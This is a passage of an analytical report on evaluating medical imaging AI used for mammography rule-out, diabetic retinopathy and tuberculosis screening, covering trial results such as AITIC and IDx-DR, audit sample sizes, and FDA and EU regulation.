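England's EDITH trial will test triage where missed cancers have longer to grow, because women there are screened only every three years. About 660 interval cancers are expected in each group. If triage and double reading turn out equal, the trial could rule out a rise in interval cancers of more than about 12%. MASAI could not rule out a rise of up to 18%, even though its result favoured the AI.

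## What must be shown when nobody looks at some scans?

In MASAI at least one radiologist read every mammogram, so a person could still catch a cancer that the AI had scored low. Under rule-out nobody reads the low-scoring mammograms, so the next chance to find such a cancer comes when the woman notices a symptom or attends her next screen, two or three years later.

Rule-out also makes the AI's missed cancers harder to detect. When radiologists read every mammogram, they can find these cancers by recalling women with low AI scores for further tests. Once nobody reads the low-scoring mammograms, these recalls stop, however many cancers the AI misses. Before rule-out begins, an evaluation must therefore measure how many cancers radiologists find in the mammograms the AI would clear. Afterwards, the programme needs some way to keep checking for missed cancers.

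### The trial in Córdoba

A Spanish trial called AITIC tested rule-out in live screening without any woman depending on the AI alone. Elías-Cabot and colleagues report the results in *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026). Between March 2022 and January 2024, they enrolled 31,301 women aged 50 to 71 who had come for routine screening in Córdoba. They excluded women with breast implants or symptoms of cancer, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Artificial Intelligence in Breast Cancer Screening Programs (AITIC)*.

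Every mammogram went through two reading strategies. According to the registration copied in BiotechHunter's *Artificial Intelligence in Breast Cancer Screening Programs*, the standard strategy had two radiologists read each mammogram independently, without AI or a consensus discussion. In the AI strategy, the version of Transpara used in MASAI first scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. Mammograms that scored 1 to 7 were classed as normal without a human reading them, and two radiologists read the rest with the AI's support.

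| | Standard double reading | AI strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations that people read | 31,301 | 11,384 |
| Human readings | 62,602 | 22,768 |
| Recall rate | 4.8% | 5.5% |
| Share of recalled women who had cancer | 13.2% | 13.2% |
| Cancers found | 198 | 228 |

The AI strategy needed 63.6% fewer readings. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis*, a summary of the paper, gives the non-inferiority margin as a 5% relative difference, so the AI strategy could find up to 10 fewer cancers, or recall up to about 75 more women, and still count as no worse. It found 15.2% more cancers (confidence interval 6.6% to 24.4%), so it easily met the margin for detection.

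The recall rate did not meet the test for non-inferiority. It rose by 14.8%, with a confidence interval of 9.0% to 20.6%, so even the smallest plausible rise is well over the margin. Two trade reports got this wrong. Allegretto, in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, writes that the recall rate achieved non-inferiority, and Bahl (2026), in *Breast Imaging in Focus*, adds that the rise was not statistically significant.

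The failure matters less than it may seem, because the percentages imply about 220 extra recalls for 30 extra cancers, or seven or eight per cancer, the same ratio as for a human second reader in the Dutch data. But the rise is a little surprising, because nobody can recall a woman whose mammogram goes unread. The radiologists must have recalled many more of the women whose mammograms they read. They could see the AI's marks and knew that the AI had put these mammograms in the most suspicious third.

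### Where the strategies differed

The AI strategy alone found 54 cancers and standard reading alone found 24, for a net gain of 30. These cancers divide up as follows.

| Cancers | Scored 1 to 7 (19,917 examinations) | Scored 8 to 10 (11,384 examinations) |
|---|---|---|
| Found by both strategies | 0 | 174 |
| Found only by the AI strategy | 0 | 54 |
| Found only by standard reading | 11 | 13 |

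All of the gain came from the mammograms that people read with the AI's help, where the AI strategy found 41 more cancers than standard reading. Rule-out can only reduce the number of cancers found, and here it reduced it by 11. If the radiologists had read the high-scoring mammograms as they did without AI, the total would have fallen from 198 to 187. That 5.6% loss exceeds the 5% margin even before allowing for chance. AITIC therefore supports using rule-out and AI support together, but it does not show that rule-out alone is no worse than double reading.

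The 11 lost cancers were mostly hard to see. ScreenPoint Medical's *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026) reports that only one of the two standard readers had noticed anything in 91% of them, which must be 10 of the 11. Another pair of radiologists might well have missed several of them.

We can also use this detail to estimate what triage would have achieved at the same threshold. One reader picked at random from each pair would have found about half of those 10 cancers, plus the one that both readers saw, or about six in all.

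| Who reads the 19,917 low-scoring mammograms | Total human readings | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 62,602 | 239 |
| One person | 42,685 | About 234 |
| Nobody | 22,768 | 228 |

In all three rows, AI still supports the reading of high-scoring mammograms, and more cancers are found than the 198 found by standard reading. Going from one reader to none would save another 19,917 readings and miss about six more cancers, or one for every 3,300 readings saved. Removing the second reader in the Dutch programme would miss one for every 1,200 readings saved. The approaches in the first two rows would also recall more healthy women, though the published figures do not show how many.

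ScreenPoint Medical, which makes Transpara, compares the 11 cancers with the 54 that standard reading missed. That leaves out 13 other cancers that the AI strategy missed, which its two readers cleared despite the AI's high score. The fair comparison is 24 against 54, which still favours the AI strategy by a wide margin.

### Can a gain for some women offset a loss for others?

The 54 women and the 24 women are different people. A programme that adopted the AI strategy would find some women's cancers earlier and leave other women's cancers to grow, and the second group would gain nothing from the change.

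Most changes to screening miss some cancers that the old method would have found. In Stockholm, replacing the second radiologist with AI would have missed eight such cancers but found 19 others. In Córdoba, the rate of cancers found rose from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 women. No woman knows beforehand whether a change will help or harm her, so each can reasonably prefer the strategy that gives her the better chance. If every missed cancer ruled out a change, a programme could never switch to a better method, because two methods seldom find exactly the same cancers.

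That argument works if the losses are an unavoidable part of the gain. In AITIC, this was true of the 13 cancers that AI-supported readers passed, since the same readings produced the gain of 54. But a programme could avoid the other 11 losses and keep the gain by using AI support on high-scoring mammograms and continuing to read the rest. In exchange for those 11 losses, the programme has 39,834 fewer readings to do, which would take a radiologist working at the Norwegian median about 13 years. That may be a good exchange in a service short of radiologists, but its defenders have to justify it by the reduction in readings, not by the 54 extra cancers detected.

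The cancers also differ in how likely they are to cause harm. OncoDaily reports that the AI strategy found 10.1% more invasive cancers and 35% more in situ cancers. Given totals of 228 with the AI strategy and 198 without it, that is 16 more invasive cancers and 14 more in situ. So almost half of the net gain were cancers still confined to the milk ducts, some of which might never have caused harm. The AI strategy also found a higher proportion of small, low-grade invasive tumours that had not spread to the lymph nodes. These may be dangerous cancers caught early, or slow-growing ones that would have stayed small.

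Interval cancers would normally help to decide between these explanations, but AITIC, like any paired study, cannot supply a separate count for each strategy.

### Nine of the 11 were in tomosynthesis

In AITIC, 17,333 women had an ordinary digital mammogram, which is a flat X-ray picture. The other 13,968 had tomosynthesis, in which the machine takes X-rays from several angles and a computer assembles them into thin slices. Nine of the 11 cancers in scans that nobody read under the AI strategy were in tomosynthesis examinations.

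| | Digital mammography | Tomosynthesis |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in readings | 62.1% | 65.5% |
| Cancers in unread examinations | 2 | 9 |
| Rate per 1,000 unread examinations | About 0.2 | About 1.0 |
| Change in cancers found per 1,000 women | 1.6 more | Stable |
| Change in recall rate | 1.3 points higher | Stable |

If the risk of losing a cancer to rule-out were the same for tomosynthesis and flat images, nine or more of the 11 lost cancers would be in tomosynthesis only about 2% of the time. According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva, the programme assigned women to the machines at random, so differences between the women are unlikely to explain the result. The AI may be worse at reading tomosynthesis, or the radiologists may be better at it, because the slices can show a tumour that overlapping tissue hides in a flat image. A cancer counts as lost to rule-out only if radiologists found it,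 so better reading by radiologists makes rule-out look worse even when the AI's performance is unchanged.

Almost all of the net gain in detection came from digital mammography. With tomosynthesis, the AI strategy found about as many cancers as two radiologists did, with about a third of the readings. That might satisfy a programme that wants to save work. But the 15% increase in cancers found across all 31,301 women does not describe either group well, and a service that uses only tomosynthesis should not expect it.

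### Simulations from Norway

Two Norwegian studies estimated what rule-out would miss, using either far more old examinations or newer ones. *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system* (2025) covers just over a million ordinary mammograms taken at ten centres between 2004 and 2021. The researchers looked at the 70% of examinations with the lowest AI scores, about 712,000, all of which two radiologists had read at the time.

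Those examinations included 107 of the 5,977 cancers that screening had found, or 1.8%. Finding the 107 took about 1.4 million readings, or 13,300 per cancer. The median Norwegian radiologist would need more than four years to do 13,300 readings. This is the strongest argument for rule-out, because it is hard to think of another medical task that takes so much skilled time for so little benefit.

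The study also gives some idea of how many obvious cancers the AI would discard. For 12 of the 107 cancers, both radiologists had given a score above 2 on the five-point scale, so neither had much doubt that something needed attention. That is about one in 59,000 low-scoring examinations. These cases would be the hardest to explain to the woman concerned.

A more recent study by Moshina and colleagues used 30,724 Norwegian tomosynthesis examinations. Yao and Chae report that a strategy based on the AI's scores could cut human readings by about 70% while missing 2.7% of the cancers found at screening. They describe it as sending only high-risk examinations to a radiologist. Keeping one reader for every examination could at most halve the readings, so a 70% cut must leave many examinations unread by people. Giving the AI the women's earlier examinations as well did not significantly change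 its accuracy.

The 2.7% is lower than AITIC would suggest. Even if all 198 cancers found by standard reading in Córdoba had been in tomosynthesis examinations, the nine unread ones would make up 4.5%. Fewer than half of the women had tomosynthesis, so the true share was probably nearer 10%. The difference may be due to chance, since nine is a small number, or to different thresholds or recall rules. In Norway, a consensus discussion dismisses many findings that only one radiologist has flagged, and a cancer dismissed that way does not count as found at screening. Córdoba's standard strategy had no such discussion, so faint cancers that only one reader noticed were more likely to be counted.

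Both simulations are weaker evidence than the AITIC trial in Córdoba, because nobody working from old records would have predicted the 14.8% rise in recalls there. The same limit applies to the simulated automation in Germany's PRAIM study, published as *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*.

### How many unread scans would someone have to check?

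After a programme stops reading low-scoring mammograms, the obvious safeguard is to have people read a random sample of them. The sample has to be surprisingly large. Suppose that a fraction *p* of the cleared mammograms contain a cancer that a reader would find. The chance that *n* checks find none is

(1 − *p*)^*n* ≈ e^(−*np*)

If the true rate of missed cancer is *p*, the chance that *n* checks find none falls to 5% when *np* is about 3. So if *n* checks find no missed cancer, the programme can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 3/*n*. After 1,000 such checks, the true rate could still be 3 per 1,000, more than five times the rate in AITIC's unread group. To show that the rate is under 0.1 per 1,000, the programme needs 30,000 such checks.

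The programme probably won't get through 30,000 checks without finding a cancer. At the rate in the million-examination Norwegian study, about 0.15 per 1,000, it would find four or five on average. Even if the true rate were 0.05 per 1,000, half the limit, the chance of finding none would be only 22%. Each cancer found means the programme has to check more scans to show that the rate is below the limit.

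| Missed cancers found in the audit | Checks needed to show a rate below 0.1 per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 |
| 1 | About 47,000 |
| 2 | About 63,000 |
| 5 | About 105,000 |

In the invented population of 100,000 women, the AI cleared 60,000 mammograms and saved 120,000 readings. Checking 30,000 of those mammograms in a year would use a quarter of the saved readings with one reader per check, or half with two. Checking 5% a year would require few readings, but reaching 30,000 would take ten years, and the maker would have replaced the software long before then. England's national programme screens over two million women a year, so 30,000 checks would be a small share of the mammograms an AI might clear there.

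A national average can still hide a local failure, such as an AI that misreads images from one hospital's new X-ray machine. If a hospital's AI clears 12,000 mammograms a year and people check every one without finding a cancer, the upper confidence limit on the rate of missed cancers is still 0.25 per 1,000. Estimates for small groups of women are also uncertain. In *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool*, radiologists found 0.6 cancers per 1,000 among ordinary women whom the AI had scored low, close to AITIC's rate. Among women with previous breast surgery, the rate was 0.7 per 1,000, but the confidence interval ran from 0.1 to 4.1.

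A programme can do this checking most cheaply before anyone stops reading scans, by running the AI silently beside its usual double reading. Two people then check every low-scoring mammogram at no extra cost. In the invented population, that would supply 60,000 checks in the first year. Later, the programme could sample most heavily just below the threshold, where missed cancers are probably most common. It would still need some checks among the very lowest scores, in case the AI regularly gives a 1 to a particular kind of tumour.

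### What a human check cannot find

All of these limits apply to cancers that a reader would notice. In the screening examinations used in *Comparison of Artificial Intelligence Detection and Short-Term Breast Cancer Risk Models*, double reading found 524 of the 741 cancers diagnosed within two years, or 71%. Readers find a much smaller share of the cancers in mammograms that an AI scores low. Two radiologists read each of the 712,000 low-scoring Norwegian examinations and found 107 of the 732 cancers, or 15%. The other 625 appeared as interval cancers.

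If the Norwegian proportions held, the total rate could therefore be as high as about 0.7 per 1,000 even when an audit showed a rate below 0.1 per 1,000. The audit is still useful because rule-out has to match human reading, so the cancers that people would have found are the right ones to count. But it can't support a stronger claim, such as that a low score means a woman has no cancer.

Interval cancers include the tumours that people would miss, but they take time to appear and are a poor measure of small changes. Suppose Norway had used rule-out on those 712,000 examinations, and half of the 107 lost cancers had caused symptoms before the next screen. Interval cancers in the group would have risen from 625 to about 680, barely enough to distinguish from chance. In a group the size of AITIC's 19,917, the same rates would mean a rise from about 17 to 19, which is too small to detect.

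A radiologist who reads a mammogram also sees whether the image is good enough to read. If the image leaves out the part of the breast that contains a tumour, an AI could give it a low score. Elías-Cabot and colleagues, quoted in Radiology Business' *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting*, call for automated image quality checks and continuous monitoring of the AI's performance before any programme adopts their workflow.

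### The law on unread mammograms

Few programmes could leave scans unread at present. American rules require every mammography report to name the physician who interpreted the mammogram, according to eCFR's *Quality standards*, so a physician must interpret each one. The same rules require physicians to read at least 960 mammograms every two years to stay qualified. If an AI cleared 64% of mammograms, about 2,600 women would have to be screened for one physician to read that many.

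Transpara's American clearance and European certificate cover it only as an aid to a physician reading the mammogram, as ScreenPoint Medical acknowledges. A programme that copied AITIC's strategy with this product would use it outside its approved purpose. Regulators have approved AI to work without a human reader on some other kinds of examination, but each approval applies to a particular product and use.

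In Britain, the Royal College of Radiologists' *Regulating the use of AI in healthcare* (2026) describes autonomous AI as "not currently permissible or well-evidenced", though it expects this could change. The College wants the required evidence to increase with the AI's autonomy and the harm a mistake could do. It also wants the regulator to review significant software updates. For rule-out, that would mean restarting the count of clean checks. Guidance from the British Institute of Radiology is firmer and treats AI only as an aid to human judgement.

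Article 72 of the EU AI Act will also require providers of high-risk AI to monitor it throughout its life, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *EU AI Act brings radiology AI oversight into daily practice*. A provider whose AI clears mammograms that nobody reads would have little to monitor until interval cancers appeared, unless the screening programme paid people to read a sample of those mammograms.

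Nobody has settled who would be liable for a cancer missed in a mammogram that no person read. The Royal College of Radiologists notes that there is little case law on AI errors in healthcare. It lists several proposals, including joint liability for the maker and the hospital, and sole liability for the maker when the AI works autonomously.

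## What must be shown when AI reads alone?

Under rule-out, people still read every scan that the AI flags as suspicious. When AI is the sole reader, it gives the result of every examination, including the abnormal ones. Breast screening has not really tested this role, because even in Stockholm's "AI alone" strategy, radiologists discussed the scans the AI flagged. Two other kinds of screening do use AI as the sole reader. American clinics have been able to use it this way for diabetic eye disease since 2018, and the World Health Organization (WHO) has accepted it for tuberculosis since 2021.

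AI first read alone for these diseases largely because many patients had nobody to read their images. An abnormal result also leads to a further examination or a laboratory test before anyone starts treatment, which limits the harm a false alarm can do. A missed case gets no such follow-up, so an evaluation has to count misses using a better test than the images the AI reads. It also has to check whether the AI does things a human reader does without being asked, such as rejecting a blurred image.

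### The trial of IDx-DR

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. This damage, called diabetic retinopathy, can lead to blindness, and treatment works best if doctors find it early. American guidelines recommend a yearly check for people with no or mild retinopathy and a treatment assessment for people with anything worse. The AI system IDx-DR sorts patients into these two groups. A clinic assistant takes two photographs of each eye, and within seconds the software either reports whether the patient has more than mild retinopathy or reports that the images are too poor to judge.

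Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, tested IDx's system at ten American primary care practices. Between January and July 2017 they enrolled 900 people with diabetes but no known retinopathy. The staff who took the photographs had never photographed an eye before and had four hours of training. IDx paid for the trial, but a separate company locked the software beforehand and kept the results from IDx until the end.

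For the reference standard, expert photographers took a second set of pictures of the same eyes. These were stereoscopic and covered more than twice as much of the retina as the pictures the AI used. Each patient also had a scan that measures the thickness of the retina, to find swelling at its centre (macular oedema). Three readers at a specialist centre in Wisconsin graded the photographs without seeing the AI's results.

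This test was harder than the usual one, in which experts grade the same pictures as the AI. An almost identical version of the software had a sensitivity of 97% in a laboratory study of the usual kind. But if the picture leaves out the damaged part of the retina, the patient goes untreated however well the AI reads it, so an evaluation of an AI that reads alone should count that as a miss.

The researchers fixed their accuracy goals in advance, after discussing them with the FDA.

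| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Level the trial had to rule out | 75% | 77.5% |
| Level the researchers aimed for | 85% | 82.5% |
| Result | 87.2% | 90.7% |
| 95% confidence interval | 81.8% to 91.2% | 88.3% to 92.7% |

Abràmoff and colleagues report that the AI exceeded the goals of 85% and 82.5%. Both estimates were above those goals, but the study tested only whether the data ruled out the lower pair of figures. The results are still consistent with a true sensitivity of 82%.

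The AI flagged 173 of the 198 people with more than mild retinopathy. Few of the 25 it missed were urgent cases. It flagged 37 of the 38 people whose reference photographs showed sight-threatening disease, or 47 of 51 when the researchers also counted swelling that appeared only on the thickness scan. Missed cases of milder disease could still be caught at the next yearly check if those people came back.

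These figures leave out 73 people without a complete result. Forty of them had no reference grading. If the AI were wrong about all 40, its sensitivity would fall to 80.7%, which still passes the test. The AI rejected the images of the other 33, even after staff had tried repeatedly and widened the patients' pupils with eye drops.

Ten of those 33 people had more than mild retinopathy, so the AI's value depends partly on what a clinic does when the AI rejects an image. If the clinic refers all 33 to a specialist, 183 of the 208 people with more than mild retinopathy get a referral, or 88%. If it refers none of them, 83% do. Referring all 33 would also send 23 people with mild or no retinopathy to a specialist, lowering specificity from 89.5% to 86.3%. These specificity figures do not include the researchers' adjustment for recruiting extra high-risk patients.

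### When the alternative is no examination

The trial can't show whether the AI is better or worse than an ophthalmologist, because no ophthalmologist examined the patients in the ordinary way. Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists looking into the eye found only 33%, 34% and 73% of cases by the same grading standard. But for many patients the realistic alternative was no examination, because fewer than half of people with diabetes have their eyes checked as often as recommended. *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence–Based Grading of Diabetic Retinopathy in Primary Care* attributes this partly to the need for a referral, the cost and time of a visit, and the lack of specialists in some communities.

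An AI in the family doctor's office can remove that first obstacle. In ACCESS, a randomised trial described in *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints*, autonomous AI raised the share of young people with diabetes who completed screening to 100%. But patients with an abnormal result still have to visit the specialist to be treated.

Many patients don't attend follow-up appointments after screening. *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment*, a review of six studies, includes an American study of patients who had not had an eye examination in the past year. With AI, 35.5% of 279 patients attended follow-up within three months, compared with 12% of 117 without it. The AI in that study worked alongside human graders, so the figures don't measure the effect of AI reading alone. They suggest that an immediate result helps, but that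 most patients may still not attend.

This affects the AI's value more than people may expect. Suppose 240 of 1,000 people with diabetes have more than mild retinopathy, about the same share as in the trial. Half of the 1,000 have regular eye examinations, and the specialist finds 73% of cases. The AI finds 87%, but only 35.5% of the people it correctly flags then see a specialist.

| Who has the AI test | People whose disease a specialist finds or confirms |
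|---|---|
| Nobody | 88 |
| Only those who miss their eye examinations | 125 |
| Everyone, in place of eye examinations | 74 |

The same AI helps if the clinic offers it to people who miss their examinations, and does harm if it replaces examinations that people already attend. The estimate for replacement is probably too pessimistic, since people who already keep their appointments would be more likely to attend a follow-up. But an evaluation of an AI that reads alone has to establish what would have happened to these patients without it, and how many of those it flags see a doctor.

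A service that already reads everyone's images must instead compare AI with its existing readers. In England's national programme, trained people grade the photographs. EyeArt, a rival product that the FDA's *K200667* (2020) cleared for the American market, had a sensitivity of 95.7% for referable disease in 30,405 consecutive English screening episodes. That is higher than IDx-DR's sensitivity, but replacing England's graders would require evidence that EyeArt does as well as they do, because patients would get a reading without EyeArt.

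### Bad images and different standards

According to the 2026 review *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, IDx-DR's maker reports that more than 1,000 clinics use the software. Results from ordinary use vary more than the trial might suggest, partly because doctors disagree about which patients an AI should refer. Another review, *Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management of Diabetic Retinopathy*, reports that the software's sensitivity in a Dutch diabetes service was 91% on one grading scale and 68% on another, for the same patients and the same AI results. The scales differ in how much damage counts as a reason for referral, so a service has to check that the AI's referral threshold matches its own treatment rules.

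Sensitivity for sight-threatening disease was about 62% to 64% in the Dutch service, compared with 97% in the American trial. Different patients, grading methods and software versions may explain some of the gap, but a service outside the United States can't assume it will match the trial's result.

An AI that rejects very few images may be grading some that are too poor to read. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* tested a different product from IDx-DR on photographs of 686 eyes at a community health centre in Moga, India. Human graders judged 50 eyes impossible to grade, often because a cataract had clouded the view. The AI rejected only four, so it gave results for dozens of eyes that the graders could not assess. Its higher grading rate, 99.5% of eyes compared with 96.1% of patients for IDx-DR, is therefore not evidence that it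 performed better.

The AI also found only nine of the 34 eyes with macular oedema, although its sensitivity for referable retinopathy as a whole was 79%. If an AI will read alone, its evaluation should have to show its sensitivity separately for each condition that would need treatment. The evaluation should also include images that experts consider unreadable and count how many the AI rejects. Researchers often remove these images when they assemble a test set, but then they can't measure this.

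### Tuberculosis

More than 10 million people develop tuberculosis each year, and national programmes miss an estimated three million of them. A chest X-ray can reveal the disease in people without symptoms, but many places have too few people trained to read one. In its guideline, WHO says software "may be used in place of human readers" of digital chest X-rays from people aged 15 and over. The recommendation is conditional and based on low-certainty evidence. WHO (2025) kept it unchanged in a later guideline.

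WHO's *Summary of the evidence and rationale* describes how its experts reached this decision. They had three independent evaluations of three products, which used X-rays that the makers had never had access to. The experts didn't know which product was which. For each product, the evaluators set the threshold at which the software found 90% of laboratory-confirmed tuberculosis cases, then compared its specificity with that of human readers in the same studies.

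Accuracy varied widely between places for both the software and the human readers, and the two ranges overlapped substantially. The experts concluded that the software and the readers differed little in accuracy. This is weaker evidence than a non-inferiority test, because wide ranges can overlap even if one method is usually somewhat worse. But the readers in the studies were probably more skilled than many of the people who read these X-rays in practice, who are often general practitioners with no special training. The software might therefore compare better with the readers in an ordinary clinic than it did with those in the evaluations.

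WHO separately considered using AI to screen people who have not sought care and to sort patients who come to a clinic with symptoms or risk factors, which it calls triage. (Triage in this sense does not refer to how many people read an X-ray.) Tuberculosis is much more common among the clinic patients, so the same threshold has very different consequences in the two groups. Suppose the AI has 90% sensitivity and 60% specificity in both groups, and everyone it flags gets a laboratory test.

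| | Screening in the community | Patients at a clinic |
|---|---|---|
| People with tuberculosis, per 10,000 | 100 | 1,500 |
| Cases the AI flags | 90 | 1,350 |
| False alarms | 3,960 | 3,400 |
| Laboratory tests per case flagged | 45 | 3.5 |

A programme that can't afford 45 tests for each case has to raise the threshold and miss more cases. It can't estimate how many from the clinic figures, because people in the community tend to have earlier disease that is harder to see on an X-ray. Scott (2025) notes that the right threshold for community screening is still unclear. To choose one, a programme needs to run laboratory tests on a local sample that includes people with low scores, since testing only those above the present threshold would miss the cases below it.

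A high AI score only refers someone for a laboratory test, such as a sputum test, and that test protects people from unnecessary treatment. *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection* (2026) therefore treats the software's value as depending partly on the capacity for confirmatory testing, as well as on the threshold and how well the software fits into the clinic's work. The laboratory test can't help people with tuberculosis whom the AI has cleared, because they aren't referred for it.

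An AI that reads alone may also miss diseases it wasn't designed to find. WHO lists as a drawback of tuberculosis software that it can't detect other lung problems, whereas a radiologist might notice a tumour. In the IDx-DR trial, the AI didn't flag six of the 11 people whose eyes showed a possible sign of glaucoma, or 13 of the 26 with changes that can indicate macular degeneration. It wasn't designed to find either disease, and missing them leaves patients no worse off if they would otherwise have had no examination. But it may seriously harm patients who skip an eye examination because the AI gave a normal result.

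New products also need their own evidence. WHO's recommendation covers other brands only if outside testing shows they are no worse than the original three. By June 2025, all three had newer versions and many competitors, and WHO was approving six products for use, according to EATG's *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB* (2025).

### Normal chest X-rays

Reading chest X-rays for every possible disease is much harder than looking for tuberculosis, and autonomous AI has so far reported only normal results in this broader task. *Autonomous X-ray-analyzing AI is cleared in the EU* reported in 2022 that Oxipit's ChestLink had received European clearance to read chest X-rays without a radiologist. ChestLink reports the X-rays in which it finds nothing abnormal and leaves the rest to radiologists, so its role is rule-out.

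Ridley, in *ACR, RSNA call on FDA to hold off on autonomous AI*, reports that two of American radiologists' main professional bodies asked the FDA to delay creating a route to approval for autonomous AI. They argued that nobody had established how to make sure such software would work at different hospitals.

In September 2026 the FDA cleared a DeepHealth chest X-ray product, which locates many kinds of abnormality, for use only as a detection aid, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026). Newer software can draft the whole report. Palmer (2026), in *FDA gives generative AI in radiology two breakthrough designation nods*, writes that the FDA has given two such products "breakthrough" status, which offers their makers faster review but doesn't allow them to sell the products. A radiologist would still review each draft.

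### How American rules differ by role

The FDA regulates these products according to their intended use, meaning what the maker says the software is for. Two programs with the same algorithm could therefore need different evidence.

| | Aids to detection or diagnosis | Triage and notification software | Retinal diagnostic software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who interprets the image | A clinician | A clinician | The software |
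| Accuracy of the software alone | Required | Required | Required for each result it can give, under the expected conditions of use |
| Readers' performance | Must improve with the software | No requirement | No requirement |
| Time | No requirement | Must show effective triage, such as earlier review of urgent scans | No requirement |
| User training | Labelling must describe it | Labelling must describe it | Maker must provide a training programme and test its effect on users |

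For diagnostic aids, eCFR's *Radiological computer-assisted diagnostic software for lesions suspicious of cancer* (as of June 2026) leaves all decisions about the patient to the clinician, so the maker has to show that clinicians do better with the software.

Triage and notification software alerts doctors to urgent scans, such as those showing a possible stroke. The FDA's *Classification of the Radiological Computer Aided Triage and Notification Software* (2020) says the software must not remove any case from the reading queue. It changes the order in which people read scans, whereas triage in MASAI changed how many people read each one. A case the software misses should therefore still get its ordinary reading, though perhaps later, because other patients' scans have moved ahead of it. The FDA lists that delay as a risk and uses time to review as its example of a measure of benefit.

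The rules for retinal software in eCFR's *Diagnostic Devices*, as of August 2026, don't mention readers' performance, because only the software reads the image. They are stricter about the people who take the photographs. The maker must measure how much results vary between users and between cameras, and test whether its training works. The labelling must warn that the software gives only a screening diagnosis and must not be used to screen for other diseases, and that patients should be advised to get follow-up care.

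These rules require accuracy under realistic conditions, but they don't require the maker to show that flagged patients reach a specialist or that anyone keeps more of their sight.

The FDA defended its separate classes in April 2026, when it refused Harrison.ai's request to exempt some radiology AI from review before sale. Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* reports the agency's reasoning that evidence that software can detect a suspicious spot does not show that it can judge how suspicious the spot is, and that a company's success with one product does not show that its next will work. Over several years, the FDA had put every application in one product category on hold, in each case partly because of problems with the performance testing or its results, even though many of the companies had already had a similar product authorised.

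Harrison.ai argued that radiologists would readily notice if the software's performance changed. The FDA replied that a radiologist often can't tell without a biopsy whether the AI's mark on a mammogram is right. The problem is worse when AI reads alone, because no radiologist looks at the image.

None of the American radiology classes in the table allows software to replace the clinician's reading. To sell software in the United States that reads mammograms without a clinician, a company would probably have to ask the FDA to create a new class, as IDx did for retinal software.

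### European device law

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation classifies diagnostic software mainly by how much harm a wrong decision could cause. The software is in Class IIa unless an error could seriously worsen a patient's health (Class IIb) or cause death or irreversible harm (Class III). Its role in screening matters mainly through the intended purpose that the maker declares, and an independent certification body checks whether the evidence supports that purpose. The regulation doesn't list different tests for a detection aid and a sole reader, so a product's class is a poor guide to how independently it works. IDx-DR reads alone and is in Class IIa, according to *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR*, while Vara's software for reporting normal mammograms is in the higher Class IIb.

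Vara, the German company behind the software in the PRAIM study, received that certificate in September 2026. The company says its product is the first with European certification to report a screening mammogram as normal without a radiologist reading it. At least one radiologist still reads every mammogram that the AI does not class as clearly normal, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Vara nets CE certification for autonomous breast screening AI triage*. This use of AI is rule-out, and most of the evidence it needs is the same as for AITIC's strategy in Córdoba.

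The certificate also depended on a monitoring system, which Vara says it built partly to meet the human-oversight requirement in the EU AI Act. The system tracks each site's threshold, X-ray equipment, cancer detection rate and recall rate. If any of these moves outside set limits, radiologists at that site go back to reading everything.

This should catch a large failure but is less likely to catch a gradual rise in missed cancers. In the million-examination Norwegian study, the mammograms that rule-out would have cleared contained 1.8% of the cancers found at screening. If that share tripled, the detection rate would fall by less than 4%, which a single site could not distinguish from chance. The signals Vara describes don't include human readings of a random sample of cleared mammograms, which would measure those misses directly.

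Certification doesn't oblige any screening programme to use the product. Vara itself doesn't expect programmes to adopt it immediately, and says some guidelines don't yet permit it.

### Who is responsible for a mistake?

A family doctor who uses IDx-DR usually can't check its reading, so it would be hard to hold the doctor responsible for its errors. The maker accepts liability by contract, an arrangement that *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls innovative but exceptional. Accepting liability gives the maker a financial reason to avoid errors, but it doesn't show that errors are rare.

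The clinic still takes the photographs, decides what to do when the AI rejects them and arranges the specialist appointment. A patient could lose their sight because of a failure at any of these steps, even if the AI read every image correctly. To establish who was responsible, a service would need to keep the images and record the software version, the result and what happened to the referral. These records would also show whether flagged patients were getting treatment.

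Patients whom the AI wrongly cleared are harder to find, as they are under rule-out, because a person with a normal result may not see a specialist for years. A service that uses AI as the sole reader therefore has to arrange full eye examinations, or laboratory tests for tuberculosis, for a sample of the patients the AI cleared, and someone has to pay for this follow-up.

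## Do people read worse once the AI has spoken?

In every role except sole reader, people have to catch at least some of the AI's mistakes. Most estimates of what a role would achieve assume that people read as well with the AI as without it. Experiments suggest that people often read worse with it, though how much worse depends on what they see and when.

Automation bias can lead a reader to recall a healthy woman because the AI marked her mammogram, or to miss a cancer because the AI left it unmarked. People also search less carefully for things they seldom find, so readers may do worse on a list of low-scoring mammograms, which contains hardly any cancers, than on an ordinary list. Readers who rely on the software for months or years may lose some of their skill.

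| Role | Whose reading is at risk | Main risks |
|---|---|---|
| Added reader | Anyone who sees the AI's marks while reading | Wrong marks, unmarked cancers, gradual loss of skill |
| Second reader | The people who settle disagreements | Wrong flags, and cancers the AI passed |
| Triage | The single reader of a low-scoring mammogram | Unmarked cancers, on a list where cancer is very rare |
| Rule-out | The readers of the remaining mammograms | Wrong marks, on a list where cancer is fairly common |
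| Sole reader | Nobody at the screening stage | Loss of the skill needed to take over if the AI fails |

### Radiologists given wrong answers

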